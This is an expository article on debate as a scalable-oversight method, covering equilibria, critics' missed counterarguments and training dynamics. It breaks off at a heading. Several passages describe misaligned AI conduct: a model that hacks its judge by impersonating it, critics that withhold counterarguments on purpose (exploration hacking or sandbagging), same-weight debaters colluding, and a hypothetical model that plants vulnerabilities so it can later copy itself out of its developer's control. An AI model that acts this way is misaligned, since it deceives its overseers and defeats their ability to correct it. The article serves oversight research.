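# Drawing out the counterarguments that AI debaters avoid, and how they decide who wins

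## How debate training works

Debate training has two AI models argue about a question before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers hope that winning requires honesty, so that a model trained to win will also give true answers. So far, debate training is more a research programme than a practice. A literature survey in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI company using this family of oversight methods in production.

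### Rewarding answers that people cannot check

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, and a person or a program gives it a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's policy, which is its rule for what to say, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. One can picture the policy as a very long list of possible statements with a probability beside each.

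All of this depends on the score being right. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program can compare the model's answer with the reference. For most other work, a person, or an AI model standing in for one, has to rate the answer. Irving and colleagues described three levels of difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks. A person cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. At the hardest level, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to notice, so neither demonstration nor rating gives a reliable reward. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight.

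Raters who don't understand a problem well enough may reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes raters who mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, which discourages the model from giving answers above the raters' level. Accepting wrong answers is more worrying for safety, because training reinforces whatever the rater wrongly accepts. A model can therefore learn to win through the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a model trained on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the only judge. The model began inserting commentary into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an imaginary opponent. Before training was two-thirds done, almost every solution contained such commentary. The model's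 reward went up while its accuracy went down.

Debate uses a second model to try to make up for the expertise a human judge lacks. If the judge cannot see the flaw in one model's answer, the second model might be able to point it out. But the criticism may be wrong, and the judge may be no better at evaluating it than at evaluating the answer. So the two models should take turns replying until the dispute comes down to something the judge can settle.

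### The 2018 game

Irving and colleagues turned this into a game with two debaters, whom they called Alice and Bob:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. Each debater aims to maximise its own chance of winning. One debater's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

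The judge also needs an instruction for choosing the winner, and the suggested one was to pick whichever debater "said the most useful true thing".

Their running example is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge is likely to side with Bob at first, since Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for a trip to Bali, so the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali.

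Each of those replies is a decisive counterargument, one that changes the judge's verdict on an answer. After hearing about the passport, the judge may feel quite sure that Alaska is the right answer, because nothing so far has hinted at an expedited service. The judge's confidence is therefore a bad guide to when the debate should stop. Under the 2018 rules, the debate ends when a debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement would change the judge's mind, so the judge relies on the debaters both to make the arguments and to indicate when there are no more.

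Several other rules are meant to keep debates short. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. In theory, that line can stand in for the whole tree of arguments they might have had. A debater that abandons its line loses. If Alice had answered Bob's opening with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, even if the opponent made five.

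The debaters choose their own answers, so both could answer Bali. Irving and colleagues thought this freedom was important because they didn't want any debater to have the job of fooling the judge, partly to avoid training a model to deceive. In a courtroom or a school debate, by contrast, someone has to defend the weaker case.

### Why honesty might win

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrated it with a game that people had played informally at OpenAI, in which two players can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims it is a dog, has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle.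 Every lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and each new one gives the honest player something else to check.

They acknowledged that whether the claim holds outside such games is an empirical question, and their own formal experiment was small and used images of handwritten digits. A recent test with people is somewhat encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about scientific and technological developments few of them knew, such as mirror life. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Advice from a single copy, which argued for one of the statements and took questions, did not improve accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When weaker AI models were the judges, the results were mixed.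 GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

A score of 57.6% on a two-way choice is still low. Carro and colleagues also assigned the sides, so a debater defending a false statement always faced an opponent instructed to defend the true one, and they did not train the debaters. The experiment therefore offers evidence on whether people can use a counterargument once they have it, but it cannot show that training would produce a debater that supplies one.

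Irving and colleagues' argument for training debaters depends on further hopes, which rely on the idea of an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither debater could win more often by changing only its own. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the equilibrium concerns policies, which determine how a model plays in all debates, and not the moves in any one debate. It also distinguishes local from global equilibria. At a local equilibrium, no small change of policy helps a debater, but a large one might. For example, a critic that has polished one style of objection could be stuck because rewording its objections doesn't help, even though it would win much more often with a kind of objection it never raises.

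Irving and colleagues hoped that, if the central claim is true, then at every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details and counterarguments that the other has missed. They also hoped that ordinary training methods could get close to such an equilibrium and stay there. Finally, they hoped that the resulting models would be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures, since otherwise developers would have a reason not to use debate training.

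The proposal is to reach equilibrium through self-play, in which a model plays against itself or a copy of itself and both sides learn. Self-play had already produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. It suits debate because the opponent improves along with the player, so the task gets harder at about the right rate. It also keeps the two sides close in ability, which matters because if Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that Bob could not refute.

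Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that self-play converges on optimal play, and they described a way it could fail. Both debaters might learn to be honest and to expose lies, then lose the skill of exposing lies once there were none left to expose. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI post that announced the work, Amodei and Irving conceded that there was "no guarantee that debate will arrive at optimal play".

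A simpler obstacle is that reinforcement learning can only learn from what the model tries. The algorithm samples statements from the policy and records the reward each one receives. If the policy gives an excellent objection a one-in-a-million chance, the objection will almost never come up, and the algorithm gets no evidence that it would have won. Exploration means trying statements that the policy does not yet favour in order to learn their reward. A debater that explores too little can settle into an equilibrium that is only local, and its win rate will look steady as this happens.

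### What is left after training

In the 2018 proposal, users of an AI system would normally see only its answer, not a debate. Irving and colleagues wrote that once training is over, it is enough to stop at step 2, where the model states its answer and nobody argues. A model could still debate itself to improve the answer, and Buhl and colleagues want debates to continue in the background during use so that training can go on.

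Users may never see the critic's arguments, which influence them only through the rewards given during training. When the critic exposes a false answer, that answer gets a low reward and the model becomes less likely to give similar ones. If the critic fails to expose it, the false answer gets as high a reward as a true one would have. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that a judge does more damage by accepting a bad answer than by rejecting a good one, because rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

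In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment argues that when debate is used for training, researchers should measure how often the answering model is right, regardless of the judge's verdict. Many earlier studies instead tested whether debate helps a judge reach the right verdict.

### The proposer-critic form

In most work from 2026, the two debaters have different roles. The proposer gives an answer and defends it. The critic argues about that answer without giving one of its own.

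Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both sides of a debate, using a different prompt for each role. Alice, the proposer, writes a solution to a mathematics problem. Bob, the critic, writes a critique of it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In a longer variant, Alice then writes a rebuttal. A weaker model, which never changes during training, reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The model learns from both roles. Each player reasons in private before writing, so Bob can in principle find an error in the solution and leave it out of his critique.

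Arcadia Alignment states the ideal behind this form compactly. Write *J*(*a*, *c*) for the judge's belief that answer *a* is correct after reading critique *c*. The critic looks for the critique that makes *J* as low as possible. The proposer, expecting this, looks for the answer whose lowest score is highest:

max over *a* of [ min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*) ]

The proposer's objective is to give the answer that survives the strongest critique. The inner minimum is taken over every possible critique, but a real critic makes only one or a few.

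In the 2018 game's holiday example, Bob could beat Alaska by naming somewhere better, and the judge only had to compare two places. A critic without an answer of its own instead has to show that something is wrong with Alaska. In the set-up of Kenton and colleagues, the verdict also depends on the final answer, not the reasoning, so a gap in the argument is not enough if the answer might still be right. Their prompts therefore told Bob to find "the single, outcome-changing error". They note that this can require the critic and the judge to work out the correct answer themselves, which is much harder than spotting a bad step.

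Bob, at least, is also no longer free to argue for what he believes. His reward is 1 − *r* whether Alice is right or wrong, so talking the judge out of a correct answer raises it. One of the prompts told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, because the reward had overridden the instruction. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the critic agree or disagree with the proposer, so that both can win or both can lose. However, they used their version to test judges and did not train the debaters.

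In either version, the proposer has no reason to volunteer the flaw in its own answer, and the judge, by assumption, cannot find it unaided. The judge therefore depends on the critic to point it out. The central claim of the 2018 paper is about how hard it is to refute a lie, but even an easily refuted lie can go unrefuted. Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility that debaters might not use good counterarguments that they don't want people to know about. A critic might also never come across the right one. If the critic withholds or misses the decisive counterargument, training can reward a wrong answer. In the holiday example, had nobody mentioned the expedited service, the judge would have sent the traveller to Alaska and rewarded Alice for it.

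## Theory: how one missing counterargument changes the winner

Alice and Bob could have said many other things in their short holiday debate. If they had ten possible statements at each of six turns, there would be a million possible debates, and the judge would read only one. These debates form a tree, with the question at the root and a branch for each statement. The judge's verdict on one path is useful only if the other paths would support it.

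### When one path can stand for the whole tree

In principle, one can work out who wins such a tree by working backwards. At the last turn, the debater who speaks picks a winning closing statement if there is one. That determines the best statement at the turn before, and so on back to the opening answer. Buhl and colleagues describe a hypothetical procedure along these lines, which generates every argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges rule on every path. Running it would take far too much computation, and debate is meant to get the same result from a single path.

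That works if debaters leave things out for good reasons. Suppose Bob raises one objection to Alice's answer and never mentions another. If Bob always chooses his best objection, the judge can ignore the second one, because it would have helped Bob no more than the first. Otherwise, the judge can't infer anything from its absence. Irving and colleagues compared the situation to Go. An amateur who watches one game between two professionals learns something about which of them is better, even without being able to evaluate the moves. The amateur would learn much less about whether the opening was any good from a game between two beginners.

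The simplest case has two steps. Alice gives an answer *x*, Bob gives one reply *y*, and the judge *H* either accepts the answer (1) or rejects it (0). Alice can win if

∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*x*, *y*) = 1

In words, there is an answer *x* that the judge accepts for every reply *y*. This is the yes-or-no version of Arcadia Alignment's max-min formula.

Training never tests "every reply". It tests the replies that the critic actually makes, which form some smaller set *C*, so the condition becomes

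∃*x* ∀*y* in *C* : *H*(*x*, *y*) = 1

This is easier to satisfy. Suppose Alice says that 91 is a prime number, and the judge can check any one division that Bob proposes. If Bob only ever tries 2, 3 and 5, Alice wins, because none of them divides 91. She would have lost if he had tried 7. If Alice says that 97 is prime, she wins whatever Bob tries. Shrinking *C* can therefore let a false answer win, but it never makes a true answer lose. In longer debates, the formula alternates between the two sides, and a true answer can lose if the proposer overlooks the rebuttal that would save it.

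### What optimal play makes possible

Irving and colleagues used the same formula to work out which problems a limited judge could decide. They replaced the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If this judge only has to check a proposed solution, it can handle the problems in the class NP. Adding one reply takes it a level higher. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, it reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer.

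One of their examples is counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are below 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million), and gives separate totals for the lower and upper halves of that range. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, Alice splits it in two and gives a total for each part, and they repeat this. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of totals adds up correctly and whether that last number is prime.

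But Bob has to pick a half that Alice has miscounted 20 times in a row. If he ever picks a half she has counted correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win. Suppose Alice always keeps her error in one half. A Bob who picks correctly 99% of the time gets all 20 picks right in about 82% of debates. At 90% accuracy, he does so in only 12% of debates, and if he guesses, he does so about once in a million.

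Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) reduce the judge's job further in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Alice writes out an entire computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation made of a million simple logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits: 20 to identify Bob's gate, and three for the gate's claimed output and two inputs. They proved that a judge who reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows a fixed hint for each question length. But if Bob points to a correct gate, Alice wins, even if a thousand of her other gates are wrong.

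Both theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They hoped that near-optimal debaters would still try to be honest, sometimes missing an argument but not misleading the judge on purpose. They conceded that this was "far from a solid argument".

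### A worked example

Even a debater with good intentions can do a lot of damage by missing an argument. Suppose a proposer can give either a true or a false answer to a question, and one counterargument is decisive against the false answer. The proposer's chances of winning are as follows.

| Proposer's answer | Against ordinary criticism | Against the decisive counterargument | If the critic uses it with frequency *q* |
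|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60% | does not apply | 60% |
| False | 70% | 10% | 70% − 60% × *q* |

The last entry is an average. The critic makes ordinary criticisms in a share 1 − *q* of debates and uses the decisive counterargument in the rest, so the false answer wins

0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q* = 0.7 − 0.6*q*

The true answer wins more often than the false one when 0.6 is greater than 0.7 − 0.6*q*, that is, when *q* is greater than 1/6. If the critic uses the decisive counterargument in 20% of debates, the false answer wins 58% of the time and training favours the true answer. If the critic uses it in only 10%, the false answer wins 64% of the time and training favours it, even though the judge rejects the false answer nine times out of ten when the counterargument is used.

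In general, the threshold is (*f* − *t*)/(*f* − *d*), where *t* is the true answer's win rate and *f* and *d* are the false answer's win rates against ordinary and decisive criticism. If the true answer were harder to defend and won only 40% of the time, the critic would need to use the counterargument in half of all debates. If the counterargument swayed the judge so little that the false answer still won 65% of the time against it, honesty would not be the better strategy even if the critic used the counterargument every time.

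Some debate rules reduce how much the critic needs to know. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a proposer says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support a claim, when at most half do. The proposer must then be misdescribing at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks at random from the papers said to support the claim has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 1/4, chance of finding a misdescribed one. In the worked example, a frequency of 1/4 would be enough.

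The critic's odds get worse if the debaters must break down the claim about each paper in the same way, because the chances multiply. With two levels, the critic finds the flaw in 1 debate out of 16, which is below the threshold, so the protocol repeats the debate. Three runs would give a 17.6% chance of finding it at least once. The method also needs arguments that still hold when a few steps are wrong. If an argument has 100 steps and all of them must be right, a random pick finds a single bad step only 1% of the time. Li and colleagues' rules let the critic win outright by showing that an argument is too sensitive to single errors. This protects the judge from false answers, but a true answer would also lose if its only known proof were a long chain of such steps.

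### Why the critic might not learn the counterargument

In the worked example, the critic is also trained to win, and the decisive counterargument raises its chance of winning against the false answer from 30% to 90%. Despite this large gain, training may not teach the critic to use the counterargument quickly. That depends on how often the critic already uses it.

A language model assigns a score to each thing it might say, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training then adjusts the scores. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope that training follows in the simplest case, where there is one situation and a fixed list of options. For a statement *a*, it is

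π(*a*) × [*r*(*a*) − *r̄*]

Here π(*a*) is the probability of the statement, *r*(*a*) is its expected reward, and *r̄* is the policy's average reward. The part in brackets, called the advantage, is how much the statement's expected reward exceeds that average. In the worked example, the decisive counterargument has a reward of 0.9 and the critic's average reward is 0.3 + 0.6*q*, so the slope is 0.6*q*(1 − *q*). When *q* is tiny, the advantage is large, but the slope is tiny because it contains *q* as a factor.

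The table below shows how much this matters, assuming that the critic has only two options (the decisive counterargument and an ordinary criticism) and that the proposer always gives the false answer. Each update uses a step size of 0.4, as in Mei and colleagues' analysis.

| Starting value of *q* | Slope | Updates to reach 1/6, using exact slopes | Chance of using the counterargument at least once in 30,000 debates |
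|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.006 | about 210 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00006 | about 21,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000006 | about 2.1 million | 3% |

The third column is optimistic because it assumes that the trainer knows the exact slope. Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact slopes, a policy of this kind always reaches the best option eventually if that option's probability starts above zero. Real training has to estimate the slope from what the critic happens to say. The last column gives the chance that the counterargument comes up at least once in *n* debates, which is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At one in a million, 97% of training runs of this length would never contain the counterargument, so it could not affect them.

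Using the counterargument once is not enough either. If the critic has a 1 in 10,000 probability of using it, tries it and wins, the update raises that probability to less than 2 in 10,000. One time in ten, the critic would lose despite using it, and the update would lower the probability.

Only debates in which the proposer gives the false answer count towards the 30,000. If it does so in 5% of debates, the critic needs 600,000 debates to get that many chances. Some uses of the counterargument may also not contribute to training. In the training scheme of Kenton and colleagues, the program picks one turn of each debate at random, samples several versions of it, and learns only from those. In their three-turn variant, if the program picks the proposer's rebuttal, the critic learns nothing from any good point it made in that debate.

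The probability of a good statement can also fall during training. Mei and colleagues give an example with three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts out choosing them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time, the first update raises the score of the second-best option over four times as much as that of the best, because the second-best is nearly as good and is chosen five times as often. If the policy instead starts at 5%, 1% and 94%, it quickly settles on the best option. A critic with an adequate stock objection is in the same position as the first policy. The more it relies on that objection, the less it has to gain from a better one and the less often it tries one.

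Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind most of today's methods, can drive the probability of the best response close to zero while the average reward rises the whole time. In their example, the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six (unrelated to the 1/6 above). The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially with the required accuracy. This happens even with exact gradients and the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. It is a worst case, and they also proved that some algorithms avoid it by regularly moving the reference point for that penalty to the latest version of the model. But it means that a critic that could find the decisive counterargument before training may be worse at finding it afterwards, despite winning more often.

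Exploration that deliberately seeks out unusual responses can greatly reduce the number of responses that someone has to score. But in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved that, within their framework, the number of responses the model has to generate still depends on how rarely the starting model produces good ones, whatever the algorithm. In debate, a good exploration method could therefore save the judge a lot of time, but the critic might still have to generate an enormous number of candidate replies.

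These calculations all treat a counterargument as a separate item on a list, which makes language models look worse at learning than they are. The same point can be worded in many ways, and *q* is the total probability of all of them. Models also generalize from one statement to another. A critic rewarded for checking the units in one solution becomes more likely to check them in others, so it is better to think of *q* as the frequency of a kind of objection than of a single sentence. And a critic that reasons before answering can consider many replies and choose one. If such a model starts out using the right kind of objection 1% of the time, learning should be easy. The calculations are worrying for objections that the model almost never considers, or that it considers but deliberately leaves out.

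### Stable training that is not an equilibrium

Now suppose *q* is exactly zero. The proposer wins 70% of debates with the false answer and only 60% with the true one, so it learns to give the false answer every time, and training pushes it back if it tries the true one. The critic wins 30% whichever ordinary criticism it makes, so it has no reason to change. The win rates stay at 70% and 30%, and training appears to have finished.

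But the critic could win three times as often by using the counterargument. The two policies are therefore an equilibrium only of a smaller game that leaves out the critic's best move. In the full game, the proposer always tells the truth at equilibrium, and the critic would use the counterargument at least 1/6 of the time if it ever saw the false answer.

The softmax never makes a probability exactly zero, but a probability of one in a million has nearly the same effect. If a small adjustment to the model's weights made the counterargument 10% more likely, the critic's chance of winning would rise by 0.00000006. For practical purposes, the two policies are at a local equilibrium but not a global one. In the worked example, the critic's shortfall from its best possible win rate is always the slope divided by *q*, so when *q* is one in a million, the slope can be negligible while the shortfall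 is 60 percentage points. Huang and colleagues make the general point that a flat slope is good evidence of a near-optimal policy only if the policy gives the best response reasonably often.

This is why Buhl and colleagues treat the two kinds of equilibrium separately in their safety case. To show that training has reached a local equilibrium, they would check that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. They offer much less support for the claim that a local equilibrium is also approximately global. Their main worry is deliberate withholding by the debaters, but they also say that training might simply get stuck, and that they have no good evidence against this. A developer would need a separate way to test for missed replies.

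Theorems about debate tend to assume that this problem doesn't arise. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how players can learn to play well when there are too many possible statements to list. Its efficient algorithms rely on an oracle, a subroutine that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far, with some random noise added to the payoffs. The paper measures success by regret, the gap between a player's total reward and what the player would have earned by always making the best single choice. In the worked example, a critic that never uses the counterargument builds up a regret of 18,000 wins over 30,000 debates against the false answer. The critic would discover this if it had the oracle, but otherwise it has no way of knowing that it has missed anything.

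The proof in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) needs something similar. The paper's protocol is designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can locate the flaw. Under certain conditions on the problem, the proposer provably answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at equilibrium. One requirement is that the critic's average payoff is very close to the best it could achieve. For 95% accuracy (ε = 0.01), the shortfall must be less than 1% of the reward a proposer gets when its opening answer matches the critic's estimate. The critic in the worked example gives up 60 percentage points, so a theorem of this kind would not apply to it.

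### Forgetting how to refute lies

Suppose instead that training goes well. The critic learns the counterargument, *q* rises above 1/6, and the proposer switches to the true answer. The worked example shows how the critic could then forget how to refute lies, as Irving and colleagues feared. If the proposer tells the truth in a share *p* of debates, the slope for the critic's counterargument becomes

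(1 − *p*) × 0.6*q*(1 − *q*)

As *p* approaches 1, the slope approaches zero. The proposer stays honest because the critic is ready to use the counterargument, but once the proposer is honest, the critic gets no reward for staying ready. The same model handles every question, so updates from other questions can still change the critic's weights, and *q* may drift up or down. If *q* falls below 1/6, the proposer again gets more reward for lying than for being honest.

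The problem is more serious the further *q* has fallen by the time the false answers return. In the simplified model, the critic needs a couple of hundred updates to recover from 1%, but over two million to recover from one in a million. For most of those two million updates, the proposer would earn more by lying.

The prover-estimator theorem assumes that the critic responds nearly optimally to every possible proposer, including ones that no longer appear in training, which rules out forgetting. Li and colleagues offer a protocol with a stronger property: honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other side does. The critic can follow one fixed recipe for choosing what to challenge, instead of a strategy that may depend on the proposer's in complicated ways, and they argue that this makes training more stable. A fixed recipe should also be easier to learn and retain.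 However, an honest proposer with a correct claim beats every critic under these rules, so until proposers start lying again, a critic that has dropped the recipe does no worse than one that still follows it.

Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles in their experiments. Because a win rate can stay level while both sides keep changing, they matched proposers against critics from points in training 5% of the run apart. The critic stopped clearly improving about a quarter of the way through, and the proposer at around 40%. After that, the results were fairly stable and they saw no clear cycling. This is encouraging, but even at its best the proposer got about a quarter of the problems wrong, so the critic always had false answers to practise on.

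## Theory: why a decisive counterargument may go unsaid or fail

The calculations above depend only on how often the critic uses the decisive counterargument. To raise that frequency, a developer also has to know why it is low, because a method that helps a critic think of the counterargument may not work on a critic that is withholding it.

### Five cases

An example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues can be adapted to show the possibilities. Alice, the proposer, submits a large change to a program and defends it as correct. Her code relies on a library function, and the library's documentation supports what she says about it. But the live system runs a different version of the library, in which the function behaves differently. If Bob points this out, the judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code. Alice could still win for any of these reasons:

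1. Bob has not found the counterargument. He reads the code line by line and never thinks to compare versions.
2. Bob could make it but withholds it. He has noticed that the mismatch opens a security hole, and he wants the hole to stay open.
3. No debater can find it at a feasible cost. Suppose the fault is instead a rare interaction somewhere in a million lines of code. Both debaters are confident that such a large change contains a serious bug, but neither can say where.
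4. Bob makes it and the judge does not believe him. The judge trusts the documentation that Alice cited.
5. The rules leave no room for it. Alice says that the documentation describes the behaviour she needs, and that her code follows the documentation. Both statements are true, and only the impression they give is false. If Bob has to pick one of her statements and dispute it, he has nothing to pick.

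| Why the counterargument fails | What an observer would see | What kind of repair could work |
|---|---|---|
| The critic has not found it | It is missing however one asks, but turns up now and then in a very large number of attempts | More or better exploration, or a more capable critic |
| The critic withholds it | It is missing from debates, but the same model produces it when someone words the request differently or retrains the model slightly | Training on examples of the argument from another source, and checks on whether the critic is giving up reward |
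| No debater can find it | Both debaters doubt the answer, neither can name the faulty step, and more attempts do not help | Rules under which the critic can win without locating the flaw |
| The judge does not believe it | It is in the transcript, and the verdict stays the same | A better judge, or more turns in which to support the point |
| The rules leave no room for it | It appears as soon as someone relaxes the rules | Different rules |

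An observer can identify only the case where the judge doesn't believe the counterargument by reading transcripts. In the other four cases, the transcript may not contain the counterargument, and the observer has to change the prompt, the number of attempts, or the rules to find out why.

The example of the misleading impression comes from debates between people that Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* (2020). They solved the problem by asking in every round which answer is better, given everything said so far. The critic can then dispute the overall impression as well as a single statement. Other rules can also block criticism by accident. Kenton and colleagues, for example, worry that their word limits on the critic exclude some substantive criticism.

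A judge's disbelief is harder to fix. Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random mistakes to average out over training, but not systematic ones, such as favoring claims that appeal to emotion or a common bias. More exploration could make the systematic mistakes worse, because a debater that tries more statements will also find more that mislead the judge. Some true points are also hard to argue for. An experienced researcher may know that a plan is bad from having seen many like it, but have no chain of reasons that would persuade an outsider.

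### What a withholding critic would have to know and want

Researchers call deliberate withholding during training "exploration hacking". *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. The formal definition has two conditions. First, on a meaningful share of the training prompts, the model almost never produces the behaviour the developer hopes to reinforce. Second, the model is capable of that behaviour, meaning that a similar prompt or a small change to the weights would bring it out.

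The second condition is meant to distinguish withholding a counterargument from not knowing one, but it does so imperfectly. A critic that has drifted into relying on one stock objection might also be a small change of weights away from a better one, even if it isn't avoiding the better one strategically. Jang and colleagues offer their capability tests as possible heuristics and invite improvements.

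In debate, the behaviour in question is giving a good counterargument that the critic wants to keep hidden. Brown, Kirch and colleagues give an example in a 2026 post on exploration hacking in debate. Suppose a company uses a model to write its internal software, and the model plants vulnerabilities that it intends to use later to copy itself out of the company's control. If the company then trains the same model as a critic of code, each vulnerability it exposes makes it more likely to expose the next, so it would rather lose the debate than point one out.

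This requires a lot of the model. Jang and colleagues list five requirements, each of which depends on the ones before it. Applied to a critic, they are:

1. It knows that it is in training, that something scores its arguments, and that the scores change how it will argue in future.
2. It tends to think about such consequences when deciding what to say.
3. It can work out which counterarguments to avoid.
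4. It acts on the plan reliably, debate after debate.
5. The behaviour survives the training updates.

To withhold a decisive counterargument deliberately, a critic must also have a goal beyond the debate that outweighs winning, which an ordinary critic lacks. In experiments, Jang and colleagues found that models trained to underperform could resist later reinforcement learning, and that frontier models sometimes reasoned about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training.

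The plan is harder to carry out for some arguments than for others. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, exploration hacking is easy when the model already knows what would earn the reward and that action is very different from anything it might do by accident. Revealing a secret flaw in an operating system meets both conditions. The model can avoid ever mentioning the flaw, and random variation in its wording will not produce the details. A habit such as checking the units in a calculation is much harder to suppress, because many ordinary criticisms come close to it.

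A critic can avoid only one kind of objection and use every other objection it knows. Jang and colleagues call this partial under-exploration. It can look like successful training because the reward curve can still rise and level off.

### Why the reward works against withholding

In the worked example, withholding the decisive counterargument lowers the critic's chance of winning by 60 percentage points whenever the false answer comes up. The debaters cannot make up this loss by sharing the winnings, because the game is zero-sum, so anything Bob gets in return for letting Alice win has to come from outside the game.

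When one model plays both Alice and Bob, its two roles together earn 1 whoever wins, so the model as a whole loses no reward when Bob keeps quiet. Training can still push Bob to speak up because it compares his possible critiques with each other. In a common method, the program samples several critiques of the same answer and makes those that score above the group's average more likely, without counting Alice's reward. The program would then reinforce a critique that contains the decisive counterargument, but if none of the samples contains it, there is no example of it to reinforce.

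So a critic that withholds the decisive counterargument has to do so extremely consistently. In the simplified model from the previous section, a critic that uses it once in 100 debates soon learns to use it often. To have an even chance of never using it in 30,000 debates against the false answer, the critic's chance of using it in any one debate must be below about 1 in 43,000.

But a slip is only the start of the correction. Brown and colleagues break the process into five stages, and withholding survives if any one of them fails:

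- Training has to include questions on which the critic would withhold something.
- The critic has to slip on some of them.
- The slip has to change the reward, which may not happen if the judge is unreliable.
- The change in reward has to alter the policy. A single score at the end of a long debate gives little indication of which statement earned it.
- The alteration has to carry over to other questions. A critic that learns to expose one vulnerability might go on hiding the rest.

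All of these failures can occur without any cunning on the debater's part. A noisy judge or a narrow set of questions would protect a debater that withholds counterarguments carelessly as well as one that does so skilfully. The zero-sum reward does discourage withholding, but how strongly depends on the rest of the training set-up.

### Two debaters with the same weights

Self-play keeps the debaters equally capable, but it also makes them likely to leave out the same things. Some of these omissions are unintentional. If the model has never learned that library versions can differ, neither Alice, who writes the code, nor Bob, who reviews it, will notice the problem.

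Shared weights matter more if the model has something to hide. If an aim leads it to plant a flaw when it plays Alice, it has the same aim when it plays Bob, unless the prompt for the critic's role changes that. Bob can then keep quiet about the flaw without any signal or agreement, because each debater can predict what the other will do by considering what it would do itself. The post *a conceptual framework for exploration hacking* describes the result as a coalition of misaligned models that rarely try valid counterarguments to dangerous proposals.

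Using different models would make it less likely that every critic leaves out the same argument. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* considers an ensemble in which one AI happens to try what another avoids, so the trainer can use the first one's success to teach the second. It isn't known how far that training would generalize to other things the second AI avoids. Two different models may also be less evenly matched, a problem self-play was supposed to prevent.

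### Two positions on collusion

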